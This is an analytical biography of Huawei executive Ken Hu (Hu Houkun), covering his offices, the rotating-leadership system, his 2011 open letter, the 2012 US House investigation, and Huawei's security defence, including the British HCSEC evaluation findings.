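# Ken Hu (Hu Houkun): His Career at Huawei

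## Career and offices at Huawei, 1990 to 2026

Ken Hu (Hu Houkun) has worked since 1990 at Huawei, a technology company in Shenzhen, China. He rose through sales positions, and from 2011 he was one of three executives who took turns leading the company for six months each. His last turn ended in March 2024. Since spring 2026 he has been an ordinary member of the board.

Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded Huawei in 1987. Its first large business was equipment for telephone networks; smartphones and AI processors came much later. Huawei's shares do not trade on any exchange. Guo Ping, one of Hu's two partners in the original rotation, told Lev-Ram (2013), in *Huawei’s Guo Ping on his company’s unusual governance structure*, that only employees hold shares, and that not all of them do. At that time, about 74,200 of some 150,000 employees were shareholders.

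Huawei was still small when Hu joined. When Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), the other partner, arrived three years later, in August 1993, it had 600 employees, more than 200 of them research engineers. Xu recalled this in an essay for *Time* magazine, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 translated in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026).

### The sales posts and the deputy chairmanship

Nearly everything on record about Hu's first twenty years at Huawei comes from Huawei. The fullest of the short biographies attached to its announcements about him accompanies the *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* for October 2023. According to it, Hu holds a bachelor's degree in science from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and an executive MBA from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. The MBA appears in the 2022 biography but not the 2019 one, so he may have earned it in between. He joined Huawei in 1990 and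 went on to be president of the China market, regional president for Latin America, president of global sales, chief sales and service officer, and chief strategy and marketing officer.

The order of those five posts is fairly reliable. Huawei's website biography, *Mr. Hu Houkun (Ken Hu)*, lists them in the same sequence, and Huawei's *Rotating and Acting CEO Tenure Notice* (2013) lists them in exact reverse, starting with the most recent. Huawei gives the years he was born (1968) and joined the company, but no other dates before 2011. All five posts must fit into the two decades between his joining and 2011, but these biographies do not give details such as how long he spent in Latin America or when he took over global sales.

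Huawei's company biographies credit Hu with helping to build its worldwide sales and service network and with a large part in its expansion abroad, but they cite no figures, contracts or customers. Xu wrote in his essay that China kept postponing its licences for third-generation mobile networks, which pushed the company to look for buyers overseas. Huawei had 22,000 employees and close to $4 billion in revenue in 2002, and by 2010 its sales had reached 185.2 billion yuan. Hu held senior sales posts during some of that growth, but the biographies don't give enough detail to determine how much he contributed to it.

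Hu addressed the American government in 2011 as chairman of Huawei USA, but the start of that chairmanship is harder to date. The 2023 biography lists it between global sales and the post of chief sales and service officer, while the website lists it after all five operating posts. According to the 2013 notice, Hu was still chairman of Huawei USA in April of that year, when he was already deputy chairman of the parent company. He therefore held the American post alongside others, and its position in the lists does not show when it began.

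The deputy chairmanship (some sources translate the title as vice chairman) is the first of Hu's offices that outside reports help to date. Huawei first published its directors' names, with profiles and pictures, in its annual report for 2010, according to Light Reading's *Huawei Profits Climb 30% in 2010*. Light Reading dated the election of those directors to the end of 2010, while a Huawei press release of April 2011, carried by RCR Wireless, dated it to the beginning of 2011. The Fonecast's *Huawei annual profit up 30 per cent* (2011) quoted Hu as deputy chairman on April 18, 2011. He therefore had the title by that day, most likely from the election a few months earlier, though he may have held it before Huawei made its directors' names public.

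As deputy chairman, Hu headed the human resources committee by April 2013, which made him responsible for developing the company's leaders and its organisation. He also headed the cyber security committee, later the Global Cyber Security and User Privacy Protection Committee (GSPC). This was a wide remit for someone with a background in sales. His partners had different backgrounds, as Xu had run the wireless product line and Guo's earlier posts included chief legal officer.

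### The rotating CEO, 2011 to 2018

Huawei's senior managers took turns chairing its executive management team for years before anyone held the title of rotating CEO. Guo told Lev-Ram that the consulting firm Mercer helped Huawei set up the team in 2004 and proposed that Ren chair it. Ren did not want to, so he asked the other members to take turns, and eight of them did.

Ren described the change in a year-end message to staff, which Zhu and Huang (2011) reported for Reuters in *Huawei begins CEO rotation to pave management succession*. The eight executives had previously taken turns at more modest duties, such as drafting documents. Now an acting CEO would in effect be the top leader during his six-month term.

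Ren's stated reason was that rotation serves a company better than dependence on one person. He added that the acting CEOs paid more attention to strategy and left more of the daily decisions to the business groups. Guo traced the model to an American management book, *Flight of the Buffalo*, which describes migrating birds that cross the ocean in a V and take turns leading.

Outsiders mostly saw a succession plan. Ren was 67 and disclosed in the same message that he had undergone two cancer operations. Ji Yongqing, who had written a book about Huawei, told Reuters that the company was entering a "post-Ren era". David Wolf, a Beijing consultant who had done research funded by Huawei, agreed about succession, but in SHINE's *Huawei rotates 3 co-CEOs* he emphasized that the system was a way for Ren to stop strong executives from leaving. Asked whether the rotation was permanent or a stage in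 a handover, Guo said it was too early to tell. Any handover was slow, since Ren was still CEO when the rotating CEO title was dropped in 2018.

Guo said the acting CEO had two main duties during his six-month turn, which were to take responsibility for the financial results and to lead in an emergency. The 2013 notice for Hu's turn described the role in grander terms, making the acting CEO responsible for the company's "survival and development", and added that he convened and chaired the executive management team. He could decide some matters alone, but others, including senior promotions and changes to the salary structure, needed the team's agreement. He kept his seat on the team after his turn ended. Business plans and targets went to the full board, which met monthly with Ren present.

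Huawei's announcements distinguish between the "rotating" CEO, a title all three men held throughout, and the "acting" CEO, the one whose turn it was. Hu's biographies list him as rotating CEO from October 2011 to March 2018, but the three men took six-month turns, so each was acting CEO for only six months in every 18. Hu's turn from April to September 2013 is documented, and Guo was acting CEO when Lev-Ram met him in February 2013. If the order was the same from the start, Hu took the first turn, in October 2011, and Xu took the second, in April 2012.

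Counting forward in the same way gives Hu the turns that began in October 2014, April 2016 and October 2017. The system ended with the last of these. This calculation makes him acting CEO for five of the thirteen turns, or thirty months in all, more than either of the others, but it assumes that nobody ever swapped. The sources also differ slightly on the starting point. Ren's message is from December 2011, and Xu dates his own appointment to 2011, but Guo spoke of the three becoming rotating CEOs in 2012. Guo was perhaps thinking of April 2012, when Huawei first publicly named the three.

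### The board election of March 2018

In March 2018 Huawei elected a new board and replaced the post of rotating CEO with that of rotating chairman. Yang (2018) reported the main changes in *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes*, for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Guo, Xu and Hu moved to the new post, still serving six months at a time, with Xu first. Liang Hua became standing chairman, succeeding Sun Yafang, who had chaired the board since 1999. Ren stayed on as the only CEO.

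That left Huawei with two kinds of chairman and a chief executive, whose titles don't make clear who did what. According to Huawei's *Annual Report 2020*, the Representatives' Commission elects the chairman and the 16 other directors. The directors then elect four deputy chairmen and three executive directors from among themselves, and three of the deputy chairmen take turns as rotating chairman. During his turn, the rotating chairman leads the board and its executive committee. The board decides on strategy and operations. The committee, a smaller standing group, prepares important decisions and makes those the board delegates to it. The standing chairman presides over the Representatives' Commission, which ranks above the board and rules on matters such as the distribution of profits.

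Journalists described the division of labour in more practical terms. Yang wrote that the rotating chairman handled internal management while the standing chairman handled public relations and broad strategy. Tim Culpan of Bloomberg, in a column that TechCentral republished in December 2018, called the standing chairmanship an honorific for seniority and Liang a kind of company ambassador. He wrote that the three deputies took turns running the business and that Ren, though he stayed out of the details, was still the boss. Culpan also said that Liang chaired the board's meetings, which conflicts with the annual report. Huawei's report is the better source on formal procedure, but Culpan's account is at least as useful on who held power.

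Ren's position is the strongest evidence for that reading. He gave up his deputy chairmanship in 2018 but kept a veto on the board, according to Li's (2018) report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO*. Culpan doubted that Ren would ever need the veto, since his executives knew his views well enough not to bring him a plan he disliked. A biography that describes Hu as holding the company's "top leadership position" during his turns therefore needs to be qualified, because Hu led the board but Ren could veto its decisions.

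Huawei's reasons for the change are unclear. The company did not confirm why it kept Ren as CEO or chose Liang. In Li's South China Morning Post article, *Huawei makes first management shuffle in six years*, Bryan Ma of the research firm IDC said he could not see how the new system would help. The same election made Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou (Sabrina Meng), the chief financial officer, a fourth deputy chairman, but she did not join the rotation at that point.

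### Hu's turns as rotating chairman, and the one he missed

Huawei announces each term as rotating chairman in a brief notice. Hu's first term ran from April 1 to September 30, 2019 (Huawei, *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure*, 2019), and his second from October 2020 to March 2021 (Huawei, notice of September 2020). His third ran from April to September 2022, and *Ken Hu to Become the Rotating and Acting Chairman of Huawei* (Ranjan, 2022) includes the text of that announcement. His fourth ran from October 1, 2023 to March 31, 2024. The terms began 18 months apart.

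His colleagues' turns fit the same pattern. Guo took over in October 2018, Xu in October 2019 and Guo again in April 2020, according to Huawei's notices from those years. Pandaily's *Huawei Announces New Chairman on Rotating Basis* reported that Guo also held the chair from October 2021 until Hu took over in April 2022. Guo moved to the supervisory board that spring and Meng took his place in the rotation, according to Pandaily's *Meng Wanzhou to Serve as Rotating Chairwoman of Huawei*.

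The table lists every turn since the system began. Each row is one full round of three turns, and each date is the month the turn began. "Inferred" marks a turn worked out from the order of the names rather than from an announcement.

| First turn of the round | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018: Xu | October 2018: Guo | April 2019: **Hu** |
| October 2019: Xu | April 2020: Guo | October 2020: **Hu** |
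| April 2021: Xu (inferred) | October 2021: Guo | April 2022: **Hu** |
| October 2022: Xu (inferred) | April 2023: Meng (inferred) | October 2023: **Hu** |
| April 2024: Xu | October 2024: Meng (inferred) | April 2025: Xu |
| October 2025: Meng | April 2026: Wang | October 2026: Xu |

Hu is the only name in the right-hand column until April 2025. Xu had followed him as usual in April 2024, according to Huawei's notice for that turn, and Meng was next in line. The turn after hers should have been Hu's fifth, but Xu took it, only a year after his previous turn began.

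Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for April 2025 does not mention Hu. Earlier notices cite only the rotation system as the basis for the appointment, but this one adds "business strategy arrangements". The notice for April 2026, when David Wang (Wang Tao) took his turn, again cites only the rotation system. Huawei probably added the phrase because it was departing from the order, but it did not explain what the arrangements were. The sequence strongly suggests that Hu missed a turn, since four earlier turns came at exact intervals, but it does not show why.

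Converge Digest's *Huawei Names David Wang as Rotating Chair Succeeding Sabrina Meng* shows that Meng, not Hu, took over from Xu in October 2025, so Hu and Xu had not simply exchanged dates. Xu and Meng seem to have alternated from April 2024 to March 2026. Hu had no turn in those two years, although he was still deputy chairman and Huawei's website still listed him as a rotating chairman.

### The reshuffle of 2026 and Hu's present position

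In spring 2026, Wang formally replaced Hu as deputy chairman and immediately began a term as rotating chairman, from April 1 to September 30, while Hu remained a director, according to Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026). Wang had joined Huawei in 1997 and spent part of his career in European sales before heading the network product lines.

Caixin described the move as part of a gradual generational change at a time of slowing growth. Revenue rose 2.2 percent in 2025, to 880.9 billion yuan, after rising 22.4 percent the year before. The generational explanation is plausible only up to a point, because Wang and Hu were close in age, at 54 and 58, and Liang, who was born in 1964 and is older than Hu, remained chairman. Hu had already dropped out of the rotation a year earlier, so the reshuffle looks more like confirmation of an earlier change than a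 sudden demotion. The reason for that change is still unclear.

In mid-April 2026, two weeks into Wang's turn, Huawei's English page about Hu still listed his former titles of deputy chairman and rotating chairman.

By October the company had posted a current leadership list on its Chinese website, and the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) reproduced it in *华为管理层更新* (2026). Liang is chairman, and the deputy chairmen are Xu, Meng and Wang. Hu is listed below them, first among eight people whose title is simply director. The company updated the list because Gang He, the head of the consumer business, joined the 17-member board after Vincent Peng left, as DIGITIMES's *Huawei elevates consumer chief Gang He to board* (2026) reported; Hu's position did not change.

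Rank on this list is an imperfect measure of influence, because Ren is one of the same eight directors. But Hu has also lost his seat on the executive committee, which consists of the three deputy chairmen and four executive directors and prepares the board's main decisions. He still has a vote when the full board meets.

Xu succeeded Wang as rotating chairman on October 1, 2026, for a term ending in late March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*. Under the rules in the 2020 annual report, only deputy chairmen take turns in the role, so Hu could return to the rotation only if his fellow directors elected him deputy chairman again.

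## The 2011 open letter and the US congressional investigation

On February 25, 2011, Hu published an open letter asking the United States government to investigate Huawei. He signed it as deputy chairman and as chairman of Huawei USA. A week earlier, the company had given up a small purchase in California under pressure from Washington, and Hu wrote the letter to answer the suspicions behind that pressure. The House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei, and in October 2012 its two leaders advised American companies to buy their equipment from other suppliers.

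### The 3Leaf purchase

Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary, bought some of the assets of 3Leaf Systems in May and July 2010 for about $2 million. 3Leaf was an insolvent start-up with technology for sharing computing power across a network. Huawei got servers and several patents and hired 15 of 3Leaf's employees, according to a press report quoted in Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS and Huawei* (2011). Hu wrote in *Huawei open letter* (2011) that no other buyer for 3Leaf's intellectual property had come forward, and that the Commerce Department had certified before the May purchase that exporting the technology required no licence.

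That certificate settled only whether the technology could leave the country. Foreign takeovers of American businesses are a matter for CFIUS, a group of government agencies that reviews them for national security risks. Notifying CFIUS was voluntary, but a buyer who obtained clearance before closing could expect the deal to stand. Otherwise, CFIUS could request a filing after the sale and then recommend that the President order the buyer to undo it.

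Huawei took the risk, reasoning that some patents and less than a third of the staff did not amount to a "U.S. business". CFIUS reviews only deals that could give a foreigner control of one. In *Huawei CFIUS Redux*, the law firm Paul Hastings called Huawei's reading defensible but noted that 3Leaf ceased to be a going concern after the deal. The firm was not surprised by Huawei's choice, since CFIUS objections had stopped the company from investing in 3Com, a network security company, in 2008.

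CFIUS learned of the 3Leaf deal only after it was completed (Mondaq, 2010). Accounts differ on how the review came about. Huawei's William Plummer said the company had voluntarily invited the review and had filed on November 24, 2010 (International Business Times, *U.S. review of Huawei/3Leaf under way*). McDonald (2011), in *Chinese telecom giant calls off US deal*, wrote that the Pentagon had demanded the filing. Hu called the filing voluntary but said Huawei made it after learning that CFIUS was interested, which is consistent with both accounts.

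On February 10, 2011, Senators Jim Webb and Jon Kyl wrote to the Commerce and Treasury secretaries that Huawei had bought only parts of 3Leaf to avoid a review. The next day, CFIUS told Huawei to withdraw. If the company refused to sell the assets, CFIUS would ask the President to order the sale, according to Kelley Drye's *CFIUS Rejects Chinese Acquisition in U.S*. Huawei refused at first, which was highly unusual. The President would have had 15 days to decide, and no court could have reviewed his decision.

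Huawei gave in on February 18. Hu explained the decision by saying that the company had not intended the deal to have such an impact or attract so much attention. Paul Hastings suggested that the purchase was too small to be worth fighting over, or that the Chinese government had told Huawei to back down, but had no evidence for either. CFIUS keeps its rulings classified, so Huawei had no published reasons to answer.

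### The letter's claims

Hu's letter, about 2,100 words long, appeared on Huawei's website. The New York Times, quoted by China Digital Times, noted that he had addressed it to nobody in particular. He praised American democracy and the rule of law, and quoted Barack Obama near the start and Abraham Lincoln towards the end. In between, he discussed four allegations.

Hu wrote that the allegation of military ties rested only on Ren's years in the army. According to Hu, Ren joined the Engineering Corps in 1974 to build a chemical fibre factory, rose to a post equivalent to deputy regimental chief but without military rank, and left in 1983 when the government disbanded the corps. Hu also wrote that Huawei offered only equipment that met civil standards, and that no one had ever produced evidence of its involvement in military technologies. The trade columnist The Informer (2011) observed in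 *The United States of Huawei* that this was not an outright denial. Offering only civil-standard equipment also doesn't rule out military customers, because an army can buy civilian equipment.

Hu was more forthcoming about state finance. Huawei had received 593 million yuan (about $90 million) from the Chinese government for research and development in 2010, roughly 0.3 percent of its sales. The credit lines were much larger. The state-owned China Development Bank had offered Huawei's customers $10 billion in 2004 and raised this to $30 billion in 2009, and customers had borrowed $10 billion of it. Hu argued that this was not support for Huawei, because the customers owed the money. But rivals objected to the effect on competition, and a supplier has an advantage when its customers can borrow cheaply, even if it doesn't owe the money itself. In the same month, as The Informer reported,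 the European Commission circulated findings that cheap government loans gave Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE an unfair advantage.

On intellectual property, Hu cited Huawei's patents (49,040 applications and 17,765 grants) and its licence payments. Huawei had paid western companies $222 million in 2010, including $175 million to American firms. These figures show that Huawei invented things and paid for some of what it used, but not that it never copied. His other argument was that Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, had withdrawn a lawsuit it brought in 2003. He treated the withdrawal as vindication and didn't mention that Huawei had agreed to change the disputed products.

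On national security, Hu wrote that there was no evidence that Huawei had broken any security rules. He said that independent American companies such as Electronic Warfare Associates (EWA) audited its products down to the source code, and that Huawei would comply with any additional requirements.

Hu asked twice for a formal investigation and predicted that it would prove Huawei "a normal commercial institution and nothing more". He also said Huawei could promise not to sell products that worried American operators, but it wanted the government to specify which products those were and how long the restrictions would last.

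### The House investigation

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced its investigation of Huawei and ZTE on November 17, 2011. Its chairman was Mike Rogers, a Republican and former FBI agent, and its senior Democrat was Dutch Ruppersberger. Huawei first responded by lobbying. Fortune's *Huawei employees ask U.S. for right to compete* (2011) reported that Plummer urged the company's American staff to write to their representatives and ask for a supply chain inquiry that covered all suppliers.

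On February 23, 2012, committee staff interviewed Hu and five colleagues at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, according to Rogers and Ruppersberger's (2012) *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications*. The report lists him as acting CEO, which supports the inference that he took the first six-month turn in October 2011.

They attribute only one statement to Hu by name. He told the staff that a Chinese tax-fraud investigation of Huawei in 1998 and 1999 was a turning point that led the company to look for business abroad. (Xu's later essay instead stressed China's delay in licensing third-generation networks.) Huawei's officials believed that state-owned competitors had instigated the tax case, and they cited the case as proof that the government did not favour Huawei. The committee concluded nearly the opposite. Some of the officials had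 seemed proud of using their connections to end the case, and the committee took this as evidence that the company had influence.

In May 2012 Ruppersberger and three other members met Ren in Hong Kong. On June 12 the committee sent written demands to Ren and to Charles Ding, Huawei's representative in the United States. Ding, not Hu, testified at a public hearing on September 13.

Huawei did not give the committee most of the internal documents it wanted. The company declined to name its ten largest shareholders, the members of its internal Communist Party committee or the people on its first board, and it gave no details of the size and location of its American contracts. *Written Statement for Charles Ding* (2012) argues that the requests covered hundreds of thousands of documents, many needing translation, with three weeks to reply, and that they sought commercial secrets no responsible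 company would volunteer. The first reason is fair for a demand for "all documents" on a subject, but it hardly explains withholding a list of ten names. On the second, Rogers and Ruppersberger wrote that they had offered to receive sensitive material confidentially and that Huawei had declined.

### What the committee found

Most of the findings the committee published on October 8, 2012 are about disclosure and control. Huawei had supplied shareholder documents, but they were unsigned and the committee could not authenticate them. The documents gave Ren a veto over major decisions. Foreign employees could not hold shares, and each board nominated the candidates for the next. The committee concluded from this and from the refusals that Huawei's claim to be independent of the state was not credible. Rogers and Ruppersberger conceded that failing to provide evidence "does not prove wrongdoing"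 but counted it against the company.

In September 2012, Huawei acknowledged that it sold network and videoconferencing products to the Chinese military, and put these at 1 percent of total sales. If that share applied to 2011 revenue of $32.4 billion, the military sales came to over $300 million. They contradict the claim in Hu's letter that talk of military ties rested only on Ren's past, though not his sentence about civil standards.

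The credit figures had also changed. Hu had written that one bank alone had lent Huawei's customers $10 billion. Huawei now reported that they had $100 billion of credit available from Chinese banks and had drawn about $5.9 billion between 2005 and 2011. Different definitions may explain the gap. Officials at the Shenzhen meeting also said that the large credit lines were meant to make China look impressive, and that Huawei had to take part or lose its own loans from Chinese banks. This is harder to reconcile with the letter's reference to "normal commercial loans".

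The technical evidence was much thinner. The committee did not attempt a full review of weaknesses in the equipment and acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to review particular products thoroughly. It wrote that American companies had experienced "odd or alerting incidents" with Huawei or ZTE equipment, but did not identify any company, device or date. A former Huawei employee supplied internal documents about network services for what he believed was a cyber-warfare unit of the Chinese army. If authentic, the documents suggest that Huawei had an important undisclosed customer, but they do not show that it spied on anyone through its American equipment. The committee said that a classified annex contained "significantly more information", and readers without access to it can't judge how much of the case depended on it.

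The public argument against Huawei did not depend on proof of past spying, so a clean record, Hu's main defence, did not rebut it. The argument was that China had a motive to tamper with American networks, Huawei's equipment would provide the opportunity, and Chinese law appeared to oblige the company to cooperate if the security services asked. Even if Huawei's leaders refused, the services could recruit a technician. Audits like EWA's would not settle the matter either, because the supplier pays for them, they test one version in one configuration, and no known method finds every flaw in a finished product.

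Ding objected that Cisco, Ericsson and others also had substantial operations in China. The committee replied that a company's ownership and history mattered as well as where its products were made. That reply is reasonable if the concern is pressure on a company's leaders, but an intelligence agency could also recruit a technician in Ericsson's Chinese operations.

The committee recommended that CFIUS block all acquisitions and mergers involving Huawei or ZTE, and that government systems exclude the two companies' equipment, including component parts. It "strongly encouraged" private network operators to find other suppliers. It also urged Chinese companies to become more open, for instance by listing on a Western stock exchange. It referred former employees' allegations of bribery and immigration violations to other agencies. Hu had asked which products the government wanted to restrict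 and for how long, and the committee's recommendations covered all products and set no end date.

Huawei replied the same day, in a statement reproduced in SecurityWeek's *Huawei Responds to Allegations it Poses National Security Threat to US*. It accused the committee of relying on rumour and working towards "a predetermined outcome", citing Rogers's warning to American businesses about Huawei, which he had repeated on the day he announced the investigation. The complaint has some force, since he was advising against the company before questioning it. Huawei also said it had handed over material including ten years of board membership and a list of employee shareholders with their holdings. Rogers and Ruppersberger mention a shareholder list among the unsigned documents, but they wrote that Huawei had never told them who sat on earlier boards. The public documents do not show which account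 of the board lists is correct.

### The letter as a decision

The New York Times saw the letter as an attempt to clear the way for expansion and deals in the United States. Much more than 3Leaf was at stake, because security concerns had also kept Huawei out of a large contract with the mobile operator Sprint Nextel in 2010, as Fierce Network noted. CFIUS's reasons were secret, so it made some sense to ask for the accusations to be made public. But Hu could not choose who would investigate or what they would ask, and Huawei was poorly prepared for questions about its organisation. It did not even publish its directors' names until that spring, after he had written the letter.

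American policy did not soften. In October 2011, before the House investigation opened, the government excluded Huawei from building a wireless network for emergency services. A year later Reuters reported that a classified inquiry had cleared the company, but a White House spokesman told eWeek that no such clearance existed. If Huawei had answered the committee more fully, the committee would probably have dropped some of its findings, but its arguments about Chinese law and the limits of testing would have remained.

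The committee's own dates make it doubtful that the letter caused the investigation. In *Opening Statement for Chairman Rogers*, Rogers (2012) did recall Huawei's request at the hearing and added, "We decided to give Huawei that investigation." But the House Intelligence Committee (2011) announced in November 2011 that Rogers had ordered a preliminary review more than ten months before, so in mid-January at the latest, over five weeks before Hu's letter. The announcement presents the full investigation as a result of that review and does not mention the letter. *Chinese Telecommunications Investigation Open Hearing Opening Statement* (Ruppersberger, 2012) does not mention it either, and gives espionage, trade secrets and subsidies as the reasons.

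The letter therefore did not start the committee's inquiries, and there is no direct evidence that it prompted the formal investigation nine months later. But it gave Rogers a convenient justification and made Huawei's refusals look worse. The committee wrote that it was disappointed by the refusals, "especially given that Huawei requested a thorough and complete investigation".

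## Defending the security of Huawei's equipment

After the 2012 House report, Hu kept defending Huawei's equipment as chair of the committee responsible for its security. He argued that governments should judge network equipment by common standards and verifiable tests, regardless of the supplier's country. The fullest evidence from such tests of Huawei's products comes from Britain, where government-vetted engineers examined them for years. The engineers found serious weaknesses in the software, but British officials did not attribute these flaws to the Chinese state.

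### The GSPC

Huawei's slides on its security organisation showed the GSPC directly under Ren, with Hu as its head. The committee set strategy, policy and investment for security and privacy, and settled conflicts between strategic priorities. Below it, John Suffolk, the global security officer, developed the detailed strategy and made sure the business units carried it out. More than 2,000 people worked on security full time.

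Hu headed the GSPC by April 2013, and Huawei named him as its chair in its notices for October 2020 and October 2023. The undated biography on Huawei's website does not show that he had left the post. It lists the post among those he "has served" in, but the same list includes the deputy chairmanship, which he still held at the time. None of these documents gives the date of his appointment or names a successor.

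### The case for common standards

Hu made part of his case in forewords to Huawei's security white papers. In the October 2013 foreword, he wrote that no government had ever asked the company for access to its technology or for data on any citizen.

He faced much harder questions on December 18, 2018, when he met international reporters at Huawei's campus in Dongguan (Huawei, 2018). Canada had just arrested Meng, and Australia had barred Huawei from its 5G networks. According to the transcript in Huawei's *On the Record*, Hu said that Huawei's security record was "clean" and that its equipment had never had a serious security incident in 30 years. He added that American networks contained almost no Huawei equipment, and asked what evidence the United States could have that the equipment was unsafe.

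Hu accepted that a government might keep its evidence from the public and even from Huawei, as long as it showed the evidence to the telecom operators who had to choose a supplier. *Huawei Demands the U.S. and Others Prove Security Risk Allegations* (Sherman, 2018) reported his demand more broadly, as a call for governments to make their proof known. His position allowed for the secrecy of intelligence work but, like his 2011 letter, did not address objections about what Huawei might do in future.

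Hu also cited a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics to argue that wireless base stations would cost Australia 15 to 40 percent more without Huawei. Even if it is right, this estimate of what a ban would cost has no bearing on whether the equipment is safe.

Hu argued for verifiable security standards on March 5, 2019, when he opened a Cyber Security Transparency Center in Brussels. In the transcript published by Huawei (2019), he said that trust must be based on facts and added, "Facts must be verifiable, and verification must be based on standards." He summed up Huawei's approach as "Assume nothing. Believe nobody. Check everything." He held up the EU's data protection law, which applies the same rules to every company operating in Europe, as a model. For network equipment, he recommended NESAS, a security assurance scheme run by the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators.

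In the same speech, Hu acknowledged that the industry had no unified technical standards for security and no common system for verifying them. He was asking governments to rely on a method that was still being developed while they were already choosing their 5G suppliers.

On June 9, 2021, Huawei opened a larger centre in Dongguan, as Ma (2021) reported in *Huawei opens largest cybersecurity transparency center*. It was the company's seventh and its first in China, according to Caixin's *Huawei Opens Largest Cybersecurity and Transparency Center in China* (2021). Regulators from Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates spoke at the opening. Huawei also shared its Product Security Baseline, the security requirements for its own products, with the whole industry for the first time.

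In *Working together for a secure cyberspace*, an article about the new centre, Hu was blunter about nationality than he had been in Brussels, calling it a "misconception" that a supplier's country of origin affects the security of its equipment. He also wrote that Huawei had more than 3,000 people in security research and development and spent 5 percent of its research budget on making its products more secure. These figures measure effort, and an outsider would need test results to know what it achieved.

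### What a visitor can check

Huawei says the Brussels centre occupies 1,000 square metres on two floors and can run five testing projects at once. Visitors can attend presentations and demonstrations about the company's supply chain, research and products. These explain the procedures Huawei intends its staff to follow, but customers have to test a product to find out whether it is secure.

Customers can test Huawei's equipment in two ways. In black-box testing, they work from outside, for example by sending a product malformed data to see whether it crashes. In white-box testing, they can also examine the product's internal workings, including its source code, which can reveal errors that outside tests would miss. The Dongguan centre is also open to independent testing organisations.

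Operators run a binary, the machine-readable program that a build process produces from source code. To confirm that they have read the right code, testers must build the product themselves and compare the result with the version Huawei ships. British officials call a match "binary equivalence". Without one, testers may have reviewed the code of a different program from the one installed in the network. A match is not evidence of quality, because a badly written program can also match its source.

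### The British evaluation centre

Britain had been attempting this kind of inspection since November 2010, when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made the final decision on which products mattered for national security. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

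An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC reported on the work every year. Its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, and the members adopted their reports unanimously, so Huawei can't easily dismiss the findings as those of hostile outsiders.

In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) gives two main reasons. Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice from the same source code, and the problem appeared in all four product groups examined. Huawei also planned to keep some products in service beyond 2020, when another supplier's security-critical software in them would lose long-term support.

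The HCSEC Oversight Board's next report, *Annual Report 2019*, was harsher. It came out in March 2019, the month Hu opened the Brussels centre. HCSEC had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The NCSC concluded that Huawei's software engineering and security competence had "serious and systematic defects".

The most detailed evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei had intended the newer version to include its improvements. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, while the newer one contained six copies in two versions. This was progress, but the newer software still appeared to contain code exposed to ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities,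 some dating back to 2006.

HCSEC also looked for functions that copy data in memory without adequate safeguards, which can let an attacker overwrite memory and take control of a device. On a circuit board that handled untrusted traffic, unsafe variants made up about 11 percent of direct calls to one common family of copying functions and 22 percent of those to a family that copies text. In some places, programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that only called the unsafe one. This would have misled anyone checking the source for safe names, and the HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

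An attacker who knew of such flaws and could reach the equipment might read users' traffic or shut down part of a network. British operators had controls that made this harder. The NCSC described the defects as failures of basic engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

Years of unusually close inspection had produced no public evidence of a deliberate back door, which supports Hu on that point. But the HCSEC reports also weaken his reliance on a clean record, because equipment can contain exploitable errors for years before anyone uses or notices them. HCSEC examined only Huawei's products, so its reports cannot show whether rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia wrote better code, but they do show that Huawei often broke its own coding rules.

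### The $2 billion programme

Reporters had already asked Hu about the 2018 findings at the December meeting. He described them as help from the British government and said Huawei's board had approved an initial $2 billion over five years to improve software engineering across the company. According to the transcript in *On the Record*, the money would pay for security specialists, better laboratories and new processes. Hu also wanted to change the attitudes of tens of thousands of engineers. Much like the NCSC, he said a company could not make a product trustworthy by testing it at the end, and had to start with the design.

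One reporter asked why Huawei had taken so long, when some of the problems had come up in 2015. Hu answered that large decisions were not easy for a big company, but that Huawei had never failed after making one. British officials had first demanded proper control of software versions and build tools even earlier, in 2010. HCSEC had described many of the same defects in a 2016 report, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

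Hu also told the reporters that progress over the previous few months had been "quite encouraging". The HCSEC Oversight Board described the same period very differently. It had asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. The NCSC and the operators found the plan Huawei delivered in October unacceptable, and a presentation about four weeks later showed no substantive progress. Hu may have been referring to work inside the company that British officials had not seen, but he gave no details that anyone could check.

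The $2 billion came to about $400 million a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of the revenue Hu expected for 2018. The board was more concerned about the lack of a plan than about the amount. It welcomed the money but called it a proposed initial budget "for as yet unspecified activities". The NCSC's technical director considered five years a best-case estimate.

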